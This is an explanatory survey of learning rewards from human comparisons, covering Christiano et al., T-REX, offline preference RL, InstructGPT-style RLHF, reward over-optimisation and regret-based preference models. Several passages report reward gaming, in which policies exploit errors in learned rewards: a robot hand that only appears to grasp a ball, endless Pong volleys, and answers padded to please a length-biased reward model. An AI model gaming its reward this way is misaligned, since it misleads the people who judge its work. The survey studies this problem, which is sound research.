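Robots can also learn by copying first and then practicing, but a real robot can't make millions of attempts, and early practice may overwrite what it learned from people. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (Dodeja, Biza and colleagues, 2026) addresses both problems with a method called Q2RL. The method needs a cloned policy, a robot to run it on and a reward for success, but not the original demonstrations.

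Q2RL first runs the cloned policy a few times to estimate its value $V(s)$ from the rewards. It then assumes that the demonstrators chose actions in proportion to $\exp(Q(s,a)/\alpha)$, the same form as SAC's best policy, and works backwards to the action values:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = V(s) + \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + \alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s))$$

For a cloned walker that takes "safe" 90 per cent of the time, $V$ is 7.3 in A. With $\alpha = 1$, the estimates are 7.5 for "safe" and 5.3 for "short", compared with true values of 8 and 1. The estimates rank the two actions correctly, but the gap between them is much too small.

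SAC then trains a second policy, starting from these estimates. At each step, each policy proposes an action, and the robot carries out the one with the higher estimated value. The estimates for the cloned policy stay fixed, while those for the new policy improve with practice.

In simulation, Q2RL raised success rates from 50–60 per cent to 80–100 per cent on most tasks. On a real robot, it learned tasks such as pipe assembly in one to two hours of practice. The best results were a 100 per cent success rate on one measure and a 3.75-fold improvement over the cloned policy on another, so typical gains were smaller. The method needs a policy that gives the probability of each action, which is harder to get from the diffusion policies that many robots now use.

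Bad demonstrations do limited harm because $V$ comes from measured rewards. If the cloned walker took "short" 90 per cent of the time, Q2RL would assign that choice a value of only 1.9, and "safe" would rank higher as soon as practice revealed its true value of 8. Dodeja and colleagues still use an extra loss to keep the new policy close to the cloned one. This loss sometimes prevents a perfect success rate, but it keeps the robot's movements smooth and safe during practice.

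## Christiano et al. and T-REX: rewards learned from comparisons

DQfD and AlphaStar had both a reward and records of people playing the game, but some tasks have neither. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip on Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, by setting the force at each joint, and writing a formula that scores backflips is hard. But most people can watch two clips and say which looks more like a backflip. Preference-based reinforcement learning fits a reward model to such judgments and then trains a policy on the rewards the model predicts.

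### The Bradley–Terry model

To learn from comparisons, the learner needs a rule that connects rewards to choices. Most methods use the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952 and works much like the Elo ratings of chess players. Let $\hat{R}(\sigma)$ be the total predicted reward of a segment $\sigma$, which is a short stretch of behaviour. The model gives each segment a strength of $\exp \hat{R}(\sigma)$ and assumes that the odds of a person preferring one segment to another equal the ratio of their strengths. The probability is then

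$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \hat{R}(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat{R}(\sigma^1) + \exp \hat{R}(\sigma^2)} = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-[\hat{R}(\sigma^1) - \hat{R}(\sigma^2)]\big)}.$$

This is the logistic function of the difference in total reward. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the sum of $-\log P$ over the preferred segments.

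In the walker's world, a successful short trip earns 9, a safe trip 8 and a failed short trip −11. The model predicts that a judge will prefer the successful short trip to the safe one 73 per cent of the time, and the safe trip to the failed one practically always. The learner can use such percentages to work out the size of each gap in reward, as well as the order of the trips.

A judge who never made mistakes would be less informative, because both preferences would hold 100 per cent of the time and the learner might make the two gaps equal, with rewards of 1 for a success, 0 for a safe trip and −1 for a fall. "Short" would then be worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 and "safe" 0, so the learner would choose the wrong route. Comparing longer segments can fix this. If the judge prefers three safe trips to two successful short trips and a fall, a fall must lower the reward by more than twice as much as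 a success raises it, which makes "safe" the better choice.

Even with unlimited labels, the model leaves several things open:

- **A constant.** Adding the same number to every step's reward changes nothing when the segments are equally long. It can still change the best policy if episodes differ in length, as the higher penalty per move did in the walker's world.
- **The scale.** A more consistent judge produces larger fitted rewards for the same task. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, so researchers usually just rescale them.
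- **The timing.** If the learner sees only whole trips, it can't tell whether the safe route's 8 came as −1 and 9 or as 4 and 4.

The model also assumes that every comparison is equally hard. Sun and van der Schaar give a version for language models in which the noise depends on how difficult each response is to judge, but practitioners commonly ignore this. CPL starts from a different objection, that people judge regret instead of reward.

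### Christiano and colleagues' training loop

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this approach work with deep networks. Three processes run at the same time:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm improves it using the predicted rewards.
2. The system cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, from these rollouts and shows them to a person. The person picks the better clip, declares a tie or says that they can't compare the two.
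3. The reward model trains on all the comparisons so far, except in the Atari games, where it uses only the latest 3,000.

The reward model is an ensemble of three networks, each trained on a different random sample of the comparisons. When choosing pairs for people to compare, the system gives priority to those on which the networks disagree, although this made the results worse on some tasks. The training also allows for careless answers by assuming that people choose at random 10 per cent of the time. With this allowance, a mistaken label in favour of a trip worth 19 less adds about 3 to the loss instead of 19.

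Christiano and colleagues also kept episodes from ending when a robot fell or a player lost a life, because the ending itself reveals information about the task. Later work supported this precaution by finding that offline agents trained on wrong rewards can do well just by surviving.

### Results with human and synthetic labels

The first tests covered eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games. The learner never saw the true reward, which the researchers used only for scoring and for producing synthetic labels. Contractors gave most of the human labels. Each label took them three to five seconds, and each experiment required between 30 minutes and five hours of labeling.

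On the robot tasks, 700 labels nearly matched reinforcement learning on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the method did slightly better than with the true reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest this was because the learned reward gave credit earlier, for behaviour that usually led to high reward. Human labels were between half as efficient as synthetic ones and equally efficient, except on the four-legged Ant, where they were better. People labelling Ant were instructed to prefer a robot that was standing upright, which turned out to help it learn.

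The Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 human labels. Synthetic labels matched or came close to the true reward on BeamRider and Pong, but never on Breakout or Space Invaders. Human labels usually worked about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. With human labels, the agent never got past the first level of Q\*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, people rewarded any progress towards passing another car, and the agent beat one trained on the true score. Each result with human labels comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little.

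The method also produced behaviour for which no reward existed. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do repeated backflips and land upright. Another simulated robot learned to run on one leg with 800 comparisons. The researchers made these comparisons themselves.

On the robot tasks, training the reward model on comparisons also worked much better than training it on each clip's true total reward, probably because the totals varied so widely in size.

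### Questions asked during training and beforehand

When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout, the results were poor. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of moves. As the policy changed, it reached situations that the early clips had not shown, where the reward model's predictions were unreliable.

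DAgger addresses a similar problem in imitation by having the expert give the correct action in states the learner has reached. In Christiano et al.'s method, a person judges which of two clips is better, which is often easier than giving the correct action. If the agent finds a way to earn predicted reward without doing the task, clips of this behaviour can appear in later comparisons, and a person can mark them as worse.

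The experiment does not show that fixed sets of comparisons always fail, though. Its early clips came from a policy that had barely begun to learn, so they probably included little competent play. A fixed set with a wider range of behaviour might do better.

### T-REX: a reward fitted to ranked demonstrations

In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) tested their method, T-REX (trajectory-ranked reward extrapolation), which starts with recorded attempts ranked from worst to best. It fits a reward to the ranking with the Bradley–Terry loss, then trains a policy on that reward with PPO. It needs only the states in the recordings, not the actions.

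The Atari experiments used 12 recordings per game, which gives 12 × 11/2 = 66 pairs. That is very little data for a neural network, so T-REX cuts thousands of pairs of shorter clips from the recordings and gives each clip the rank of its recording. Some of these labels are wrong, because a good recording can contain a bad moment. For most games, the clip from the better recording starts no earlier than the other clip, which encourages the learned reward to rise as the game progresses.

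The recordings came from PPO agents that were still learning. Brown and colleagues ranked them by true score, and then repeated the experiment with rankings from online workers who watched pairs of videos:

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX, true ranking | T-REX, human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 3,457 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 253 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 0 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 3 |
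| Pong | −6 | −2 | −13 |
| Q\*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 66,082 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 655 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 1,005 |

With the true ranking, T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games and more than doubled its score in four. With human rankings, it beat the best demonstration in five. GAIL and a form of cloning that infers the missing actions never beat the best demonstration. The T-REX scores are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of three training runs.

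The human labels were fairly noisy. Brown and colleagues collected six judgments for each pair and took the most common answer, but those answers agreed with the true scores only 59 to 88 per cent of the time. Enduro had the lowest agreement, and T-REX learned nothing useful on that game.

T-REX can sometimes work without a judge to rank the recordings. On the robot tasks, Brown and colleagues ranked them in the order the learning agent had produced them, assuming that later attempts were better. The results were mostly comparable to those with the true ranking.

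### Why a ranking allows extrapolation

Suppose three recordings show a robot running 3, 5 and 8 metres before time runs out. A cloned policy can at best copy the 8-metre run, and ordinary inverse RL looks for a reward that makes the recorded behaviour nearly optimal. Ranking the recordings adds information about what changes as the attempts improve. A reward for forward distance fits the ranking and keeps increasing past 8 metres, so a policy trained on it can learn to run farther than any of the recordings. The ranking also rules out the all-zero reward, which inverse RL allows, because that reward would make every attempt equally good.

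In a follow-up, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, worked out when improvement is guaranteed. Let $J^*$ be the best possible return, $J_D$ the average return of the demonstrations and $\epsilon$ the largest error in the learned reward at any state. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1, the new policy beats the demonstrator if

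$$J^* - J_D > \epsilon_\Phi + \frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\epsilon_\Phi$ measures how far the features of the new policy's behaviour are from those of the best policy's. If $\gamma = 0.99$ and the learned reward is wrong by up to 0.01, the second term is 2. The demonstrations must therefore fall short of the best return by more than 2, plus $\epsilon_\Phi$. A poor demonstrator is easier to beat, but the learned reward still has to be accurate in states the demonstrator may never have visited.

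The same paper shows that each comparison can rule out many possible rewards. If every comparison were an independent random constraint, seven would rule out more than 99 per cent of the possible weightings of the features, though real comparisons overlap much more than independent ones would.

The extrapolation fails when something other than the goal also explains the ranking. In Pong, T-REX learned to prefer longer games that neither side won or lost by much, probably because the better demonstrations lost more slowly. Christiano's agent also played endless volleys when all its labels came from the start of training. In both cases, the fixed comparisons didn't show the learner that a long rally is worthless unless it wins the point.

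On the Ant robot, the learned reward correlated only weakly with the true one. With the better of two sets of demonstrations, the agent trained with T-REX covered a distance of 7, compared with 55 for the best demonstration and 182 for PPO with the true reward. T-REX also scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge when it learned from novice human players. Like Hero, that game requires the player to explore a maze and balance several objectives.

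A policy can score highly even when the learned reward is poor. In Q\*bert, the reward predicted the true score poorly outside the demonstrations, but PPO found a repeatable way to make an enemy jump off the edge, which earned a great many points. None of the demonstrations included this trick.

*Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) makes this criticism more generally. T-REX optimises a fixed reward, so it can perform poorly when the new policy reaches states that weren't in the demonstrations.

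### What each method requires

Christiano's method can start without any recorded behaviour, but it needs a person to make comparisons throughout training. T-REX needs ranked recordings at the start and no one afterwards. A company with archived videos of robots at different stages of development could run T-REX over a weekend with nobody present. Someone who wants a behaviour that no robot has attempted would need Christiano's method.

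Both methods need an environment for the reinforcement learning step. T-REX doesn't need one to fit the reward, because predicting which of two recorded clips ranks higher is an ordinary classification problem.

D-REX, the follow-up to T-REX, removes the need for human rankings as well. It clones the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of random noise to the cloned policy and assumes that noisier rollouts are worse. It therefore needs demonstrations that include actions, and an environment to run the policy in. *Imitating the Imperfect* points out that more noise may not always make behaviour worse in complex tasks.

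| Method | Starting data | Human judgments | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues | none | throughout training | for rollouts and policy training |
| T-REX | recorded states | a ranking before training | for policy training |
| D-REX | demonstrations with actions | none | for noisy rollouts and policy training |

These differences help explain why T-REX moved from the inverse RL row of the published table to the preference row. The inverse RL row covered methods that assume good demonstrations, whereas T-REX works with poor ones and needs a ranking. The preference row fits better because Sun and van der Schaar describe preference-based RL as similar to inverse RL, but with paired preferences in place of demonstrations. Sun's original choice still describes the procedure well, since T-REX infers a reward from recorded behaviour and then optimises it, and the term "inverse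 reinforcement learning" appears in the T-REX paper's title.

The 2025 version of the table, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, still puts "preference" in a single cell for Christiano's method and T-REX. It doesn't show whether the comparisons must exist before training or whether someone has to keep making them during training.

### Comparisons without a simulator

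The table has no row for offline preference-based RL, in which the learner uses a log without rewards and a person's comparisons of clips from it. The hospital could try this by asking doctors which of two past treatments went better. No patient would have to receive an experimental treatment during training.

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, describe OPRL, a method that searches the log for pairs of clips on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees. A person compares the clips in each pair. OPRL then uses the reward fitted to these comparisons to label every transition in the log, and runs an ordinary offline RL algorithm. In two mazes, OPRL reached 94 and 86 per cent of the score obtained with the true reward, using 10 to 15 comparisons.

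OPRL can also learn behaviour that the log never shows in full. In one test, the log contained only trips between random points in an open room. The agent learned from human comparisons to circle the room counter-clockwise by joining parts of different trips. All six participants in a user study managed to teach it this behaviour.

Like Li and colleagues in their tests of wrong rewards, Shin and colleagues found that the reward hardly matters on some standard benchmarks. On one Hopper log, an offline algorithm scored 1,152 with the true rewards and 1,193 when every reward was the same constant. In the larger maze, though, a constant reward cut the score from 135 to 31. A method that does well on the Hopper log may therefore have learned nothing from the comparisons.

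Recent work tries to learn more from each question. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, argue that asking about any uncertain reward wastes questions on behaviour that a good policy would never show. Their method trains several reward models and a value function for each, then asks about the pair of recordings whose difference in value the value functions disagree on most. If one value function rates the first recording 5 higher than the second and another rates it 3 lower, the disagreement is 8. The method also lowers the discount factor where its value estimates vary most, so that errors in the learned reward spread less. Yang and colleagues report strong results on simulated robot-arm tasks with as few as ten comparisons.

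Results from so few comparisons usually depend on error-free labels. OPRL's benchmark scores used labels computed from the true reward. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses computed labels for all but one of its datasets. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses more realistic, crowdsourced labels for walking robots and mazes. Given how often the workers misjudged the Atari videos, a real project would probably need far more than ten comparisons.

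### Asking about imagined behaviour

A learned dynamics model can generate clips for people to compare, so the robot doesn't have to run to produce them. Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) developed one such method, MoP-RL, in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*. It plans by simulating many sequences of actions, and reuses some of these simulations as clips for people to compare.

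The experiments don't test whether this reduces the number of labels, because MoP-RL and its competitor, PEBBLE, received equal numbers of comparisons. They differed in the number of rollouts. In a simple maze with 60 comparisons, MoP-RL succeeded every time after 30 training rollouts, while PEBBLE needed 200. However, MoP-RL had already used 1,000 rollouts to learn the dynamics, compared with 150 for PEBBLE's preparation, so it used about three times as many in total. In this maze, MoP-RL would need fewer rollouts overall only if the same dynamics model served several users with different preferences. When the agent saw the maze only as an image, MoP-RL used fewer rollouts even in total and succeeded 25 per cent of the time, or 69 per cent with ten demonstrations, while PEBBLE never succeeded. All the labels in these experiments were synthetic.

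Comparisons can also help correct the dynamics model. *RENEW* (2026) uses labels of which of two predicted transitions is more realistic to correct a model where a policy might exploit its errors. With 1,600 labels, this reduced the prediction errors of already trained models. Learning the dynamics from comparisons alone was far less efficient. In small simulated games, 1,000 synthetic labels produced a recognisable but wrong model, and accurate predictions required a million.

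## RLHF for language models: comparisons with fully known dynamics

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) applies Christiano and colleagues' method to language models, with people comparing written responses instead of video clips. Unlike a robot, a language model can be trained without a simulator, because the dynamics of text are fully known.

### Text generation as a decision process

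As in supervised fine-tuning, the state is the text so far and an action is one token, which the dynamics append to the text. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, the start distribution covers the prompts that users send, and an episode ends when the model outputs an end-of-text token or reaches a length limit. Because the reward usually arrives at the end, discounting favours shorter responses. With $\gamma = 0.999$, a correct answer keeps 74 per cent of its value if it takes 300 tokens, but only 5 per cent if it takes 3,000.

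A developer only has to let the model write to produce a rollout. The reward is missing, because nothing in the text itself measures whether an answer is helpful.

The dynamics are fully known only while the model writes all the text. In a conversation, the user's reply becomes part of the next state, and no formula gives its probability. The same is true of results from a search engine or another external tool. Developers can usually run the tool during training, so rollouts are still possible. Users are harder to include. A second language model can play the user, but it is a learned model of the dynamics, and the policy may exploit its errors. Recorded conversations contain only replies to the old model's answers, so they don't show how people would reply to new ones.

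### InstructGPT's three stages

OpenAI's InstructGPT avoided this problem by ending every episode after one response. If a prompt came from a conversation, the earlier turns were simply part of the starting text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they trained it from GPT-3 with the help of about 40 contractors:

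| Stage | Training prompts | Share from customers | What the contractors supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 12,725 | 11% | a written response to each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 80% | a ranking of four to nine responses |
| PPO | 31,144 | 100% | nothing |

The first stage is behaviour cloning. In the second, contractors ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of four gives six pairs and a ranking of nine gives 36, so they produced between 200,000 and 1.2 million comparisons, less any ties. The researchers trained a reward model with 6 billion parameters on these comparisons, using the Bradley–Terry loss. The model overfitted when they shuffled the pairs together, because each response appeared in up to eight pairs. They therefore kept the pairs from each prompt in a single batch. In the third stage, they used PPO to train the fine-tuned model on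 256,000 episodes, or about eight responses per prompt, and the reward model gave each finished response one score.

The contractors preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when GPT-3's prompt included examples of following instructions. A separate group of contractors, who had supplied no training data, had similar preferences.

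GPT-3 was trained to continue web text, which is often not what a user wants. Given a French prompt for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced more requests for stories, whereas InstructGPT wrote the story. The result for the small model therefore doesn't mean that it contained more knowledge than the large one. For the largest model, the PPO stage of the extra training took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to pre-train GPT-3.

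### The KL penalty

A policy trained only to maximise the learned reward could drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. Ouyang and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$. For a prompt $x$ and response $y$, PPO's reward was

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)},$$

with $\beta = 0.02$. Averaged over the policy's own responses, the logarithm is the reverse KL divergence from the fine-tuned model, so researchers call this term the KL penalty. The best policy under it is

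$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

This has the same form as SAC's best policy, except that it starts from the fine-tuned model instead of from equal probabilities.

Suppose the fine-tuned model is equally likely to write either of two responses, and people prefer the first 75 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy also writes the first response 75 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, it does so 99.998 per cent of the time, and at InstructGPT's setting practically always. At these lower settings, the penalty does little to stop the policy from almost always writing the preferred of two ordinary responses, but it does much more to discourage gibberish. If the policy always wrote the same 100 tokens, and the fine-tuned model gave each of them a probability of one in a thousand, the penalty at InstructGPT's setting would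 be about 14 points, more than twelve times the difference in reward between the two responses above.

Even with the penalty, the model did worse after PPO on some standard tests of question answering and translation. Increasing $\beta$ never fully restored the scores on two tests that the researchers examined closely, and it reduced the learned reward. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into the PPO stage worked better, although some losses remained.

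### The recipe after InstructGPT

Developers still use the same basic recipe, but often with other sources of reward. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues observe in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) that the most capable models are almost always trained with a reward model followed by online reinforcement learning. Some developers combine the learned reward with rewards from automatically checked answers, as DeepSeek did for R1.

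A language model can also supply the comparisons. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, from 2022, a model picks the response that better follows a set of written principles. Anthropic used these labels to train for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness. Model labels cost much less than human ones, but the algorithm still needs preference data. People still have to write the principles, and the reward model may learn the labelling model's mistakes.

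### Is RLHF inverse reinforcement learning?

According to Sun, RLHF is online inverse RL on offline data. Ideally, a person would score every response during training, and the problem would be ordinary reinforcement learning with an external reward. That costs too much, so developers collect a fixed set of comparisons first. The data is fixed, as in offline RL, but the dynamics are known, so the learner can still generate new responses. It fits a reward to the comparisons and optimises that reward on the new responses, as inverse RL does.

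RLHF is rightly called "online" because the learner keeps producing new behaviour. "Inverse RL" fits less well because the responses in InstructGPT's comparisons came from the model itself and could all be poor, which makes T-REX a closer match than AIRL. The data was also not entirely offline. Most of the comparisons used responses from fine-tuned models, but some used responses from PPO-trained ones, and Ouyang and colleagues note that the cycle of comparing and training can continue indefinitely.

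Sun also argues that known dynamics reduce distribution shift. This is true for the policy, which trains on text it generates. RLHF's remaining distribution shift problem is mainly in the reward model, which was trained on earlier responses and may score the policy's new ones unreliably.

### Why does RLHF beat fine-tuning?

Sun's second claim, which builds on the first, is that RLHF should beat fine-tuning whenever imitation learning beats cloning, because fine-tuning is cloning and practice with known dynamics reduces compounding errors.

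Contractors preferred InstructGPT's responses to those of the 175-billion-parameter fine-tuned model 73 per cent of the time, but the two models had also learned from different data. The fine-tuned model had seen fewer than 13,000 demonstrations, mostly for prompts that contractors had written. InstructGPT also learned from rankings for another 33,000 prompts, mostly from customers, who also supplied the evaluation prompts. The extra data could explain the improvement even if errors never compounded.

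There is direct evidence that comparisons can help without rollouts. In *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on the preferred responses in a set of comparisons, then trained it further on both the preferred and the rejected responses. GPT-4 preferred the final model to the fine-tuned one 75 per cent of the time on summaries and 73 per cent on dialogue. The model generated no text during the further training, so practice can't explain the gain. The most likely explanation is that the model learned what to avoid from the rejected responses.

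Another way to test the claim is to give cloning and inverse RL the same demonstrations. Wulfmeier, Bloesch and colleagues (2024), in *Imitating Language via Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, did this with models of up to 3 billion parameters. Their main method adds a second term to the cloning loss:

$$-\log \pi(a \mid s) + \lambda\big(v(s) + \log \pi(a \mid s) - \gamma\, v(s')\big)^2$$

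Here $v$ is a learned value for each partial text. The added term ties the probability of a token to the change in value it brings, so what comes later in a response affects the training of earlier tokens. With $\lambda = 0$, the method is ordinary cloning. On summaries and school mathematics, inverse RL improved scores by small but noticeable amounts and produced more varied responses. This supports the idea that a learner should consider more than the next token. However, the main improvements did not depend on practice, since the offline version achieved them using only the demonstrations.

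Swamy and colleagues question whether the usual argument for practice applies to text at all, since a language model can't delete a token it has already written, whereas a drifting car can steer back. This objection is good for short answers but weaker for reasoning models, which can notice a mistake and try again, as R1-Zero learned to do. Foster and colleagues also weaken Sun's argument by showing that cloning's errors need not grow quadratically with length.

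In theory, training a reward model first may bring no benefit. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, RLHF gives the same policy as fitting the policy directly to the comparisons. The main condition is that the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of reward functions. The reward model can't contain more information about people's preferences than the comparisons it was trained on, and the policy's own responses add none.

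RLHF nevertheless tends to do better in practice. The explanation Swamy and colleagues found most convincing, of those they examined, is that judging a response is often simpler than writing one. A set of comparisons too small to teach good writing directly may still be enough to learn a simple reward. Reinforcement learning then only has to search among policies that do well on some simple reward. Their summarisation experiments suggest that several other explanations, including better regularisation, don't fully account for RLHF's advantage, though they may still make smaller contributions.

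Sun's conclusion that RLHF can beat fine-tuning is therefore well supported, but compounding errors are probably not the main reason. The comparisons contain information that demonstrations lack, and rollouts help turn an accurate reward model into a policy that produces good text.

### RLHF as imitation of the preferred responses

Xiao and colleagues connect RLHF with imitation in a different way, by treating the preferred responses as demonstrations. Let $y_w$ be the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before preference training. They define a policy by its reward, $\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp r(x,y)$. Cloning the preferred responses with this policy means minimising

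$$-r(x,y_w) + \log \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp r(x,y).$$

The sum covers every possible response, so nobody can compute it. Xiao and colleagues approximate it by pretending that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ produces only $y_w$ and $y_l$, each half the time. Apart from a constant, the loss becomes

$$-\log \frac{\exp r(x,y_w)}{\exp r(x,y_w) + \exp r(x,y_l)},$$

which is the Bradley–Terry loss used to train reward models. The reinforcement learning stage then trains an ordinary language model to match $\pi_r$.

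The approximation makes a real difference. Suppose a model is equally likely to write responses A, B and C, and people compare each pair equally often. They prefer B to A 75 per cent of the time, C to B 75 per cent and C to A 90 per cent. The table shows how often each response is the preferred one, and how often the best RLHF policy would write it:

| Response | Share of preferred responses | RLHF, $\beta = 1$ | RLHF, $\beta = 0.5$ |
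|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12% | 8% | 1% |
| B | 33% | 23% | 10% |
| C | 55% | 69% | 89% |

Exact imitation would reproduce the first column of percentages, but RLHF favours C more strongly even at $\beta = 1$, the setting for which Xiao and colleagues state their result. C appears in only two-thirds of the comparisons, so it can make up at most two-thirds of the preferred responses. The reward model can still score C highest, and RLHF can then train the policy to produce it almost every time.

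Xiao and colleagues have a different explanation for the weakness of fine-tuning on preferred responses. They argue that, with complete data and unlimited computation, this fine-tuning would reach the same policy as RLHF. In practice, it spreads probability over all the preferred responses, while RLHF concentrates probability on those with high reward. This is probably part of the reason, but in the example the two methods have different goals even with unlimited data.

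### Over-optimisation of a learned reward

A learned reward only estimates what people want, and a policy can become very good at exploiting the errors in that estimate. Researchers call this over-optimisation. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may learn that longer is always better, and the policy then keeps adding text after it has stopped being useful.

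Measuring the effect with people would require a huge number of judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model from the InstructGPT project instead. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model against each one and used the gold model to measure the true reward.

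The true reward first rose and then fell, even as the learned reward kept rising. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true reward under PPO followed

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the reward model and its data. If $a = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, to take convenient numbers, the true reward peaks at 1.36 when the KL divergence is about 7. At a divergence of about 55, all the improvement is gone.

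Gao and colleagues also tested best-of-$n$ sampling, which leaves the language model unchanged and picks the response with the highest learned reward out of $n$ attempts. The true reward again rose and then fell, following $d(a - bd)$. They chose this formula using experiments with $n$ up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for $n$ up to 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons reduced the problem, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. A larger language model started with a higher true reward and gained less from training, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one's.

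The KL penalty slowed the policy's movement away from the starting model, but at any given distance the true reward was about the same with or without it. In this experiment, the penalty worked much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

Fresh comparisons may help more, because they correct the reward model on the policy's latest responses, as in Christiano and colleagues' original method. If $a$ and $b$ stayed the same after each update, dividing the training into $k$ rounds would add $b\,d\log k$ to the true reward. In the example, at the point where a single round has lost all its gains, four rounds would give a true reward of about 5.1 instead of zero. Gao and colleagues derived this from their formula but did not test it.

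The experiment also leaves out labeling error, because the gold model's labels were correct by definition. People can prefer a response that only looks good. In an early test of learning from human feedback, a robot hand learned to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. More comparisons from people who make the same mistake would not fix this.

Later work found the same pattern in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality with GPT-4's judgments and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for PPO also fits these methods. The paper also tested a correction for the tendency to favour long answers. This changed how quality varied with distance from the starting model, but it didn't prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

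## CPL and DPO: comparisons without a reward model or new rollouts

RLHF fits a reward model to people's comparisons and then trains a policy on that reward. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) and direct preference optimisation (DPO) train the policy directly on the comparisons. Neither needs a separate reward model or new rollouts during training, so both amount to supervised learning on a fixed dataset.

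Each method uses a formula that connects people's choices to the best policy. DPO's formula comes from RLHF, while CPL's is based on a different account of how people judge behaviour.

### Judging by return and judging by regret

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people compare the total reward in two clips. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, argue that people pay more attention to the quality of the decisions. They measure this by regret, the expected return that a segment's actions give up compared with the best policy:

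$$\mathrm{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big] = -\sum_t \mathrm{Adv}^*(s_t,a_t)$$

The stars mark values under the best policy. The probability of each choice still follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with negative regret in place of total reward.

Suppose a judge compares a safe trip with a short trip that happened to reach the goal:

| Basis of judgment | Safe trip | Lucky short trip | Chance that the judge prefers the safe trip |
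|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 8 | 9 | 27% |
| Regret | 0 | 7 | 99.9% |

Taking the short route was a mistake even though it turned out well, because it lowered the expected return by 7, from 8 to 1.

The two models can also disagree when chance doesn't affect the outcome. In one of Knox and colleagues' examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall it hasn't hit yet, and another shows a car escaping a crash with a scrape. The first clip has the higher return because only the scrape has reduced the reward so far. The second has lower regret, and most people would presumably prefer it.

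A judge who never errs is also more useful when judging by regret. If such a judge goes by return, the learner may be unable to tell how bad a fall is, as the previous example showed. If the judge goes by regret, they always prefer the safe trip, which is all the learner needs to know. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited error-free comparisons by regret identify a reward with the same best policies as the true one.

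To test the models on people, they taught participants a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid and collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 of them. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for the return model and 0.69 for guessing. At those losses, the regret model typically gave the person's actual choice a probability of about 57 per cent, a modest improvement on the return model's 54 per cent. The game had no random outcomes, so the test doesn't show whether people ignore luck.

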